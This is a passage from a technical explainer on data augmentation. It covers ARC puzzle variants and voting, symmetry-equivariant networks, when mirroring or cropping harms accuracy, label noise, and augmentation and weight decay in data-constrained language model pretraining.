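1. Collect 960 puzzles: the 400 training puzzles, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles. The answers that the network will have to find are not included.
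2. Make up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it, with the same change to every grid in the puzzle.
3. Give each variant its own identifier, a list of numbers that the network adjusts during training.
4. To solve a puzzle, run the network on its variants, undo the changes in each answer, and choose the most common result.

A puzzle has about 2.9 million possible variants, because it has eight orientations and the nine colours other than the background can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. The recipe uses only a small random selection of them.

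The identifiers are essential because the network solves each puzzle from only the new input grid and the identifier, without the demonstrations. Training therefore has to store the rule in the weights and the identifier. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (December 2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues replaced TRM's correct identifiers with blank or random ones, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

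Rotating a puzzle can change its rule. If shapes fall to the bottom of the grid, a quarter turn makes them move sideways. The new puzzle is consistent, because all its grids turn together, but the network can no longer rely on things in ARC puzzles tending to fall downwards. Separate identifiers reduce the problem by letting the network learn a different rule for each variant, much as the direction marker does for reversed text.

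### Three sources of the gain

This recipe uses variants in both training and the final vote, and it also trains the network on demonstrations from the puzzles it must solve. Any of these three could explain a high score.

**Training on variants.** ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, trained HRM with different numbers of variants per puzzle. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that variants improved the score significantly, but 300 per puzzle did almost as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best result, so the first few dozen provided most of the benefit. This makes sense if variants work by stopping the network from relying on a particular colour or direction, since a few dozen random changes are enough to make every colour and direction unreliable.

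Roye-Azar and colleagues trained one TRM with 1,000 variants per puzzle and one without any, but only for 2,500 of the usual 778,000 steps. By then both got about 90% of their training data right, but the network trained without variants solved only 0.38% of the evaluation puzzles. The network trained with variants solved none at the first attempt, though for 1.63% of the puzzles the correct answer was among its answers to 1,000 variants. These percentages amount to only a handful of puzzles, and so early in training they are weak evidence of how the finished networks would compare.

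A fully trained TRM solved 29.25% of the evaluation puzzles (117) when it answered each one once, in its original form. With a vote over 1,000 variants of each puzzle, the same network solved 40% (160), so the vote alone accounts for the difference of 10.75 points.

Voting can help even if most of the answers are wrong. Suppose the network finds the correct grid for 30% of a puzzle's variants, and its mistakes differ so much that no wrong grid appears in more than 5%. A single attempt then succeeds 30% of the time, but the correct grid will almost certainly win a vote over 1,000 variants.

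ARC Prize concluded that voting had limited impact in HRM and that variants mattered more in training. Models trained on many variants performed almost as well when the vote included fewer of them. This can be consistent with the result for TRM, since the two studies examined different networks. A vote over a few dozen variants may also give most of the benefit of a vote over 1,000, so shrinking the vote could do little harm even if removing it would do a lot.

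ARC Prize also trained HRM on the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560 puzzles. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so about three quarters of it did not depend on the other puzzles. HRM therefore learns each evaluation puzzle's rule mostly from variants of that puzzle's own few demonstrations. ARC Prize points out that this is legitimate, because the network never sees the test answers, but it means HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without further training.

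Even the 31% may depend partly on what the network learned from other puzzles, because all 400 evaluation puzzles were in the same training set. ARC Prize did not train a separate network for each puzzle, but expects that doing so would score about 21%, as an earlier system by Liao and Gu did with that approach.

The three parts depend on each other, so these experiments don't show exactly how much each one adds to the score. The vote works only because the network has trained on variants, and the demonstrations would be much less useful without variants to keep the network from memorising them. The combination has also worked in larger systems. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize names augmentation and further training at test time among the reasons for the top scores of both 2024 and 2025.

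### Building the colour symmetry into the network

Most of the 2.9 million variants of a puzzle differ only in colour, so a network that treated all colours alike would need very few of them. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) built such a network in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*. TRM has a different list of numbers for each colour, whereas their network keeps a separate slot for every colour at every position in the grid and processes all the slots in the same way. Swapping red and blue in the input therefore swaps them in the output.

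Some puzzles depend on particular colours, for instance if red always marks the shape to copy. The network can learn these exceptions because its puzzle identifiers also have a slot for each colour. The slots start out identical, and training can make them differ where a puzzle requires it.

With this design, the network needed only the eight rotated and reflected variants of each puzzle:

| Network | Weights | Variants per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
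|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 1,000 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 1,000 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Built-in colour symmetry | 2 million | 8 | 45.3% | 7.1% |

A puzzle counts as solved in this table if either of two answers is correct. The difference between TRM and the symmetric network is too small to be meaningful, with 95% intervals on ARC-AGI-1 of 39.7% to 49.4% and 40.4% to 50.2%. More importantly, the symmetric network reached about the same score with 1/125 as many variants. That saving may be less impressive than it looks, because HRM did nearly as well with 30 variants as with 1,000. The extra slots also multiply the computation per step by roughly the number of colours.

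The symmetry made a bigger difference in Sudoku, where the digits are interchangeable. Freinschlag and colleagues trained all three networks on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 variants of each, but did not swap digits extensively. The symmetric network solved 93.7% of new puzzles, compared with 71.9% for TRM and 63.5% for HRM. It also solved 95.5% of four-by-four Sudokus, a size it had not trained on, while the other two solved none.

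Some of this advantage may come from the network's extra layers or larger internal representation rather than the symmetry. Freinschlag and colleagues switched the symmetry off for mazes, where walls and starting points are not interchangeable, and their network still solved 88.8%, compared with TRM's 85.3%.

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained a Sudoku network with neither symmetric variants nor a built-in symmetry. It solved 98.4% of test puzzles, mainly because they made training more stable. They kept the usual variants for ARC.

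### New examples of the same rules

Recolouring and rotating a puzzle's demonstrations can remove some coincidences but not others. Suppose the rule is to copy the largest shape, and in every demonstration the largest shape also has a hole in it. The variants show that the shape's colour and direction don't matter. But the largest shape still has a hole in all 2.9 million of them, so copying the largest shape and copying the shape with a hole both fit. A new example in which the largest shape is solid would show which rule is right.

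For ARC-AGI-1, a public collection called Re-ARC provides such examples. For each of the 400 training puzzles, people wrote a program that generates new pairs of grids following the puzzle's rule, and the collection has 1,000 new pairs per puzzle. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (September 2026), Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues extended the idea to the 1,000 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They had an AI coding agent write the programs, then checked the results with automatic tests, a second AI model and their own inspection.

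They trained networks with and without the new examples, keeping the usual symmetric variants in both cases. They also compared two kinds of identifier. The standard kind gives each variant its own list of numbers, so the network has no built-in information that two variants belong to the same puzzle. The other kind combines one part for the puzzle, one for the orientation and one for the colours, plus a small correction for the individual variant.

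| Benchmark | Identifiers | Variants only | Variants and new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | separate | 60.0% | 78.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | combined | 64.9% | 80.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | separate | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | combined | 18.6% | 37.2% |

The new examples raised the score by 13 to 19 points, more than any other change Zhao and colleagues measured on ARC-AGI-2. All four gains are several times the variation between repeated runs. Combined identifiers also raised the score by two to nine points, with about a fifteenth as many numbers. The standard recipe therefore seems to waste some of the benefit of symmetry by making the network learn separately what the variants of a puzzle have in common.

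The examples helped most when they were made for the puzzle collection being tested. On ARC-AGI-2, with combined identifiers, the older examples for ARC-AGI-1 raised the score from 18.6% to 28.5%, about half the gain from the examples made for ARC-AGI-2.

All the new examples belong to training puzzles, and the scores are for evaluation puzzles with different rules, so the network must have learned something that carries over between puzzles. ARC Prize had found only a limited benefit of this kind in HRM, where 560 additional puzzles raised the score by ten points. But HRM had only a few original demonstrations of each rule, and a network may need many more before it learns the rule in a form that helps on other puzzles.

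Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between variants and new examples isn't entirely fair. One program can rotate and recolour any puzzle, whatever its rule, but to generate new examples, someone has to understand each puzzle's rule and then write and check a separate program for it, for up to 1,000 puzzles. The new examples therefore add information that the original demonstrations did not contain. With longer training, the complete system solved 84% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

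## When does augmentation make predictions worse?

Mirroring reduced the excess risk in the regression example because only the 25 sums of mirror pairs affected the label. The label could also depend on the 25 differences, for instance if a bright spot in the left half of the image counts for more than the same spot in the right half. The symmetry is then false, and mirroring removes the part of the pattern that depends on the differences.

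Let b be the variance of the part of the label that comes from the differences. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, mirroring does harm in two ways:

1. Mirrored training sets the weights on the differences to zero, so the model misses this part of the label. That adds b to the test error.
2. During training, the missing part acts like extra label noise, because it is unrelated to the sums. The noise variance rises from 1 to 1 + b, and the 25 weights on the sums fit some of it.

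Together these give

excess risk = b + (1 + b) · 25/(n − 26)

Without mirroring, the excess risk is 50/(n − 51), whatever b is. The last column of the table shows the value of b at which the excess risk is the same with and without mirroring.

| Examples (n) | Without mirroring | With mirroring, b = 0.5 | Break-even b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.56 | 1.60 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
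| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.54 | 0.026 |

In the earlier tables, the true weighted sum had a variance of 5. With 60 examples, mirroring can still help when the differences contribute more than half of that variance. With 1,000 examples, it does harm if they contribute more than about half a percent. Mirrored training can never bring the excess risk below b, while ordinary training keeps improving as data accumulates. Someone who tests mirroring on a small pilot sample should therefore test it again after collecting more data.

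Mirroring less often is a compromise between full mirroring and none. If the program mirrors each image with probability p instead of one half, a model with plenty of data keeps a fraction 1 − 2p of each weight on a difference. With p = 1/4, it keeps half of each weight, so it loses a quarter of b, and the noise in those weights adds a quarter as much error as without mirroring. At 1,000 examples and b = 0.026, the differences add about 0.026 to the test error with full mirroring or none, but about 0.013 with p = 1/4.

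### Symmetric labels, asymmetric data

Augmentation can also make predictions worse when every altered copy has the correct label. Lawrence and colleagues studied this case in linear regression, where the labels were exactly symmetric but the inputs were not. They prove that if there are more examples than weights and no ridge penalty, training on all transformed copies always helps, however asymmetric the inputs are. In the regression example, the excess risk with mirrored training remains 25/(n − 26).

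Averaging only at test time is riskier. Suppose the points in the left half of the image have variance 1.9 and those in the right half have variance 0.1. Each sum then has a correlation of 0.9 with its difference. With 60 examples, the excess risk is 5.56 without using the symmetry, 0.74 with mirrored training, and 14.6 with test-time averaging alone. Because a sum and its difference are so strongly correlated, least squares may give one too much weight and the other too little. These two errors nearly cancel on ordinary images, but averaging removes the difference, so nothing offsets the error in the sum's weight. The excess risk grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

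Mirrored training can itself make predictions worse when there are more weights than examples. Lawrence and colleagues analyse inputs that vary strongly in only a few directions, each an equal mix of a symmetric and a non-symmetric feature. With 20 examples of 50 inputs each and five such directions, the five directions contain nearly all of the pattern. The model can learn them with or without mirroring, so mirroring adds little.

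But the model also fits the label noise, which does less harm when it is spread over many unimportant directions. Mirroring reduces the number of these directions from 45 to 20. By the standard approximation for large samples, it raises the test error added by the noise from about 1.0 to about 4.3 times the noise variance.

### Digits, objects and molecules

Lawrence and colleagues measured how asymmetric real data sets are with their classifier test, which tries to distinguish original items from transformed ones. A score of 50% means no detectable asymmetry. The highest possible score is 1 − 1/(2 · group size), which is 87.5% for quarter turns and 100% for rotations in space.

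They applied the test to MNIST digits, to ModelNet40 (12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories) and to two collections of small molecules, QM7b and QM9. All four were highly asymmetric. The next table compares networks on test items in their usual orientation. It gives accuracy for digits and objects (higher is better) and the average error in a predicted property for molecules (lower is better).

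| Task | Asymmetry score | No augmentation | Rotated in training | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40 objects | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM7b, dipole moment | 89.7% | 100 | 52 | 41 |
| QM7b, polarisability | 89.7% | 7.2 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| QM9, size of dipole moment | 98.3% | 275 | 245 | 131 |

The error rate on digits doubled from 1.2% to 2.4%, most likely because the network could no longer use orientation to tell sixes from nines. Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Taco Cohen and colleagues in which rotational symmetry improved digit recognition only after the digits had been artificially rotated.

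On ModelNet40, training with rotations lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. The objects in the usual version of this collection are all aligned, so a network can use the upright position of a chair or a bottle as a clue. The network trained without rotations relied on that alignment, and its accuracy fell to 16.9% on randomly rotated objects, while the network trained with rotations still reached 62.4%. On digits rotated by random quarter turns, the unaugmented network was 40.7% accurate. About a quarter of those digits were still upright, so it must have recognised only about one in five of the others.

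Building the symmetry into the network has the same drawback. Lawrence and colleagues prove that gradient descent takes such a network through exactly the same weights even if every training item is first rotated by a different amount. The network therefore cannot learn anything from the data's usual orientation.

The molecule dataset QM9 is even more asymmetric than ModelNet40, probably because the commercial program that generated its coordinates aligns molecules by default. Surprisingly, training on rotated molecules still reduced the error for most properties and rarely made it much worse, even though all the test molecules were aligned. A high asymmetry score alone therefore doesn't show that augmentation will make predictions worse.

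### Does the orientation predict the label?

Rotating an aligned data set removes useful information only if the orientation helps to predict the label. Lawrence and colleagues propose a second measure to test whether it does. An untrained network with built-in symmetry assigns an orientation to each item, and another network tries to predict the label from that orientation alone. They repeat this with randomly rotated items, whose orientations contain no information about the label, and compare the two results.

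On ModelNet40, the network identified 12.5% of the objects from their orientation, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For the three QM9 properties tested, the error without rotation was only 2% to 5% lower than with it. A further test made orientation highly informative by turning every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the same axis. The ratio in that test was about 3.5, and an ordinary network predicted the dipole moments better than one with built-in symmetry.

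This fits the pattern of gains and losses, but it rests on a handful of tasks, and Lawrence and colleagues don't know what ratio should count as a warning. On ModelNet40, orientation alone was worth less than four percentage points, while training with rotations lowered accuracy by 16. Orientation may be more useful together with shape, since knowing which way is up makes a shape easier to interpret, and a test of orientation alone would miss this. The network may also have been too small, or trained too briefly, to learn the objects in every position.

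The second measure explains why rotation might do little harm to predictions about molecules, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that training on rotated copies may teach the network to recognise the same group of atoms at any angle. Such a group can occur at many angles within a molecule, even if the molecule itself always lies the same way. In support, they cut each QM9 molecule into neighbourhoods of bonded atoms and repeated the asymmetry test, and the score fell from 98.3% for whole molecules to 65.9% for the neighbourhoods.

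This is only a hypothesis, and the paper's own data give a reason to doubt it. Small parts of ModelNet40 objects are nearly symmetric too. The score was 55.6% for a point and its ten nearest neighbours, compared with 96.6% for whole objects, yet rotation still made predictions much worse on that dataset. So local symmetry can't be enough to produce the benefit, though it may be necessary.

The same test also works on text. Nate Gruver and colleagues trained a language model to generate crystals as lists of atoms and found that shuffling the atoms in the training data made the results worse, even though the order of the atoms has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues later trained a classifier to tell shuffled lists from the originals, and it was right 95% of the time. The original lists evidently followed an ordering convention that the language model could use, and shuffling removed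 it.

### What reveals a mirrored photograph

Photographs are also less symmetric than they look. Lin and colleagues, whose networks could spot up to 92% of mirrored Instagram pictures, used heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced the decision, then grouped images with similar clues. Besides lettering, watches and shirt collars, the clues included shirt pockets, guitars (the left hand is usually on the neck) and phones held up to a mirror.

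One group consisted of faces, in which the researchers could see no obvious clue to whether an image had been mirrored. They therefore trained a network on 70,000 portraits, and it recognised mirrored ones with 81% accuracy. Among the portraits with a visible parting, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds of all the people looked towards the left. The same network reached only 60% on a different collection of faces, so some of its clues were probably specific to the first collection.

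Cameras also leave traces that can reveal whether a picture has been mirrored. Most sensors record only one colour at each point, in a fixed pattern, and software fills in the other two. JPEG compression then divides the picture into blocks, starting from one corner. Both processes give a different result if the picture is mirrored before them rather than after. Lin and colleagues worked out that random cropping hides the trace of either process alone, but not the trace of both together. Experiments with networks trained on images of pure noise confirmed these predictions, so a network can recognise a mirrored picture even if its content is symmetric.

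These clues don't have to matter for a classifier. A parting in the hair doesn't help tell a cat from a dog, and in the exchange-rate experiments a training set of mirrored photographs was worth 96% of the original one. Mirroring is riskier if the label depends on one of these clues, for example when a network has to read signs or detect manipulated pictures. An image generator has a further problem because it imitates everything in its training set. If half of its training pictures are mirrored and not marked as such, it should learn to produce backward lettering.

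### Average gains that hide losses

Augmentation can lower accuracy for some classes even when it raises the average. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured this on ImageNet with random cropping, which cuts a rectangle out of a picture and enlarges it to a standard size. With the usual setting, the rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the picture.

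As the crops became stronger, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. These figures are averages over 20 networks, so the random starting weights can't explain the falls. But these two falls are among the most extreme across 1,000 classes, and each class has only 50 test photographs, so a fall of 22 percentage points means an average of 11 more misclassified photographs.

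Balestriero and colleagues also tested each class statistically. At 95% confidence, crops had failed to raise accuracy in 4.5% of the classes. That alone is weak evidence, since 1,000 such tests would give about 5% by chance if crops had no effect on any class. At 99% confidence, the share was 2.6%, which is more than the 1% expected by chance. The share also depended on the network. At 95% confidence, it was 1% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a newer convolutional network.

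The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, froze them and added a new last layer to identify 10,000 species of plants and animals. For one species, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training included random crops. Someone who picks the network with the highest average accuracy on ImageNet may therefore get one that does poorly on the species they care about.

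One possible cause is that the same crop can preserve the label in one class and change it in another. Balestriero and colleagues prove that a network that fits every altered copy will be biased if some copies have the wrong label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they found similar class-dependent effects with weight decay and dropout, which don't alter the images.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the apparent damage from augmentation comes from ambiguous labels. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if it shows several objects or fits two nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When the researchers rescored the networks using labels that accept every correct answer, the average drop in accuracy for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank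 from about 5 percentage points to 1. With these labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest crops.

Some losses remained. Even with the better labels, 37 classes lost more than 4 points, although none lost more than 11. Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which classes the networks confused more often after training with strong crops, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. They sorted the confusions into four types:

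| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same class | 16% | monitor and screen |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Cropping images of one class can lower accuracy on another. For example, a small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network therefore learns to label pictures of wheels "car", and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls.

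This explains why an earlier repair failed. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images in the classes that crops seemed to harm, such as wheels. The misleading crops of cars remained, and the wheels lost the usual benefit of cropping. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the networks had begun to assign to the wrong images more often, such as cars. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that minimised the sum of two errors: missing members of the class and wrongly assigning other images to it.

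| Crops | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The new method gave the affected classes nearly half the accuracy gain they would have had if mild crops were used for all classes, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. In a vision transformer, changing the crops for only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues seem to have used the same validation images to choose the crops and measure the results. The method also requires first training several networks with different crop strengths.

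Other alterations cause similar problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found that colour changes affected classes that differ mainly in colour or texture. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) studies the same question for methods that blend two training images into one. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method based on a two-player game. It reports that, in tests on five data sets, the method limited how much augmentation widened the spread in accuracy across classes.

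### Does augmentation make wrong labels worse?

An altered copy of a mislabelled image repeats the wrong label, so augmentation may do more harm when many labels are wrong. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* that augmentation always makes learning less certain, and that its risks under label noise may outweigh its benefits. They offer mathematical arguments but no experiments.

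Most of these arguments compare upper limits on the error. With augmentation, the limit contains an extra term that grows with the average distance between an input and its altered copy. But a higher limit doesn't mean a higher error. In the regression example, a mirrored input is about 10 units from the original, which is more than the input's typical length of about 7. The extra term is therefore large even when the symmetry holds and mirroring reduces the error.

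Zheng and Teng also state two conditions that are supposed to show when augmentation increases the error caused by wrong labels. Neither works:

- **A condition that can't occur.** One test compares a trained model's distance from the best model for the original data with its distance from the best model for the altered data. If all predictions lie between 0 and v, the test requires the two distances to differ by at least 2v. But no distance between such predictions can exceed v, so the difference can't exceed v either.
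- **A limit in the wrong direction.** The other test uses the average distance that an alteration moves the inputs, divided by the distance at which a prediction changes. By Markov's inequality, this ratio is an upper limit on the share of inputs that move far enough to change the prediction. The proof treats it as a lower limit. If every input moves by 0.5 and predictions change only beyond 1, the ratio is 0.5, but no prediction changes.

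Their advice is stricter still for models trained on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and intended for new ones. Augmentation makes the sources more alike, and they derive a theorem that this makes it harder to find one model that suits them all. The theorem can't be right as stated. For 1,024 almost identical sources, it implies that any model will differ noticeably from the best one for at least about 90% of them. But the best model for one of these sources would be close to the best for all the others.

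In linear regression, the effect of label noise can be calculated exactly and depends on the number of examples. When there are more examples than weights, Lawrence and colleagues' formulas show that the benefit of a true symmetry is proportional to the noise variance. At 60 examples, mirroring lowers the excess risk by 4.8 if the noise variance is 1 and by 19 if it is 4. The break-even value of b is also proportional to the noise variance, so when labels are noisy, assuming a partly false symmetry can still improve predictions.

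With 30 examples, mirroring can make predictions worse, because it leaves 25 weights, which brings the model close to the peak in its test error. In this case, mirroring helps if the noise variance is below about 0.43 and does harm if it is higher. Zheng and Teng's warning is therefore right in some cases, but the calculation doesn't support it as a general rule.

Experiments with networks also give mixed results. Zheng and Teng summarise a 2022 study by Pereira and colleagues, in which well-chosen augmentation greatly improved accuracy when the wrong labels were random, even if 80% of the labels were wrong. They find this surprising because learning is usually expected to fail once more than half of the labels are wrong, but that limit applies to two classes. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, 20% of the images in a class have the correct label and only about 9% have each wrong one,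 so the correct label is still the most common.

When the labeling errors depended on the content of the image, augmentation helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Such errors are harder to correct because they follow a pattern. If annotators regularly label huskies in snow as wolves, the wrong label is the most common one for those pictures, and every altered copy gives the network another example of the same mistake.

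## Does augmentation restrain overfitting in language models trained on little text?

Nobody has to label text for a language model, because the correct answer at each position is the next token, but the text itself is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computation spent on training language models quadruples. Developers have usually shown a model each text only once, which limited overfitting. When they run out of good text, they can still use more computation by training larger models or repeating the same text, but both make overfitting more likely.

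### What a repeated token is worth

Training a language model on the same text a second time helps almost as much as training it on new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million weights on repeated text, then worked out how many new tokens would have lowered the loss as much as the repeated ones did. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new ones. Later repeats were worth less, and their average value fell to half a new token after four or five epochs for models that processed up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight.

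The extra loss from using repeated instead of new text grew roughly in proportion to one ratio:

extra epochs · number of weights / number of different tokens

The ratio is 0.6 for a model that processes 20 tokens per weight in four epochs, and the extra loss is tiny. The ratio grows with the number of weights, so larger models tolerate fewer epochs on the same text. With a billion different tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

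### Six ways to train on the same text

Chen and colleagues tested augmentation in a much more extreme case, their model with 150 million weights trained on 75 million tokens. It began to overfit at epoch 16, when the ratio was 15 · 150/75 = 30.

They tried five kinds of alteration. Suppose the text is "the cat sat down by the fire".

- Masking replaces some input tokens with a blank. After "the ___ sat", the model still has to predict "down".
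- Random replacement puts a random token in the same place. After "the piano sat", the answer is still "down".
- Reversal gives the model some sequences backwards, with a marker for the direction.
- Fill-in-the-middle cuts a sequence at two random points and moves the middle to the end, as in "the cat / by the fire / sat down". Markers separate the parts, and the model predicts the tokens in their new order.
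- Offset prediction asks for a later token. After "the cat", an offset of 2 makes the answer "down" instead of "sat". A marker at the start gives the offset.

All the models then had to predict the next token of unaltered text. The table gives the best setting of each kind and the best combination.

| Training text | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
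| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Half of the sequences reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| Half of the sequences rearranged for fill-in-the-middle | 3.947 | 16 |
| Offsets of 1 to 5, mostly 1 | 3.870 | 60 |
| 5% random replacement, reversal and offsets | 3.805 | 68 |

The best combination reduced the model's perplexity from about 55 to about 45, but took more than four times as many epochs to do so.

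Token noise probably helps by making exact wording a less reliable clue. Once a model has memorised a passage, a short run of words can be enough to identify it. If the noise corrupts about one word in seven, and different words in each epoch, short runs identify the passage less reliably. In a linear model, such noise would act as a ridge penalty.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why random replacement beat masking. With random replacement, the model has to detect wrong tokens itself. Masked training also resembles the final task less, because the blank used in masking never occurs in ordinary text. The second reason seems stronger because, although they describe the random tokens as plausible, most tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 150,000 are nonsense in context.

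Offset prediction worked only when the model was trained mostly to predict the next token (an offset of 1). In the successful version, the offset was 1 about 64% of the time. When all five offsets were equally common, the lowest loss was 4.016, no better than with unaltered text.

Two alterations that help separately can also work badly together. Random replacement at 15% combined with offset prediction gave a loss of 3.995, much worse than either alone. The model needs the nearby context to predict a token several places ahead, and the noise damages that context. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the loss to 3.909, still worse than either alone. In the best combination, only 5% of the tokens were random.

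With fill-in-the-middle, the lowest loss was 0.068 below the plain model's and almost the same as when Chen and colleagues reversed a quarter of the sequences (3.942). They conclude that fill-in-the-middle gives no benefit, which fits the onset of overfitting better than the lowest loss. It didn't delay overfitting, and by epoch 40 its loss was higher than the plain model's. With early stopping, it would still have been the better choice. They didn't test it in combination with other augmentations, so it may help more than the table suggests.

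The lower losses made little difference on five multiple-choice tests of language and reasoning. The plain model averaged 41.0% and the best combination 42.9%, while guessing would get 40%. Models this small can hardly do these tests, so the loss is the better evidence.

### Was the plain model a fair comparison?

A more serious problem is that the plain model had almost no other protection against overfitting. Weight decay, one such protection, usually shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay value. Chen and colleagues used a value of 0.033, taken from a standard recipe. Kim and colleagues, training on 200 million tokens, found that their largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. For a model with 150 million weights, the best value was 0.8.

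Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also arrived at 0.8 for a model with 140 million weights and 100 million tokens, which is close to the set-up of Chen and colleagues. They used a higher learning rate and smaller batches as well, so the two models differed even more than the values 0.033 and 0.8 suggest:

| | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
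| Learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| Weight decay | 0.033 | 0.8 |
| Steps per epoch | 72 | 381 |
| Shrinkage of a weight per epoch | 0.14% | 60% |

The last row assumes the full learning rate and a weight that receives no gradient in the meantime. What the model learns from a single passage comes close to this case, because only that passage reinforces it, once per epoch. With strong weight decay, most of it fades before the model sees the passage again, while a pattern found throughout the text survives because it is reinforced at almost every step. In Chen and colleagues' model, hardly anything fades.

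A weight decay that suits one epoch of training is usually too weak for many. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best weight decay at 110 combinations of amount of text, model size and number of epochs. In the formula they fitted, the best value rises by a factor of about 1.6 when the number of epochs doubles, 1.8 when the amount of text halves, and 1.3 when the model doubles in size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that even a model with 30 million weights needed a weight decay as high as 1.6 when it was trained on the same text many times.

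### The case of diffusion language models

Weak weight decay had already distorted another comparison, which involved diffusion language models. A diffusion language model learns to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the visible tokens on both sides. The training program hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, so each epoch presents the same passage with different gaps.

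*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that repeated text remained almost as useful as new text for up to 100 epochs in diffusion language models, compared with about four in ordinary language models. It attributes the advantage to diffusion models learning to predict tokens in many different orders.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, traced most of the advantage to the gaps themselves. They trained models with 600 million weights for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and compared their average scores on six tests:

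| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with masked inputs | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Masking the inputs of an ordinary model gave it nearly all the advantage of a diffusion model, but stronger weight decay or a little dropout helped more than either masking or diffusion. The ordinary, masked and diffusion models all had the usual weight decay of 0.1, which was too weak to prevent overfitting in the ordinary model.

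Xu and colleagues then gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. This table shows the loss after training on 100 million tokens:

| Model | Weight decay | 140 million weights | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion | 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary | 0.8 or 1.6 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion | 0.8 or 1.6 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

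The medium-sized diffusion model was ahead of the ordinary model by 0.28 in loss with weak weight decay, but behind it by 0.06 with strong weight decay. This suggests that most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion with a poorly regularised model. The 0.06 lead does not prove that the ordinary model was better, because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its loss.

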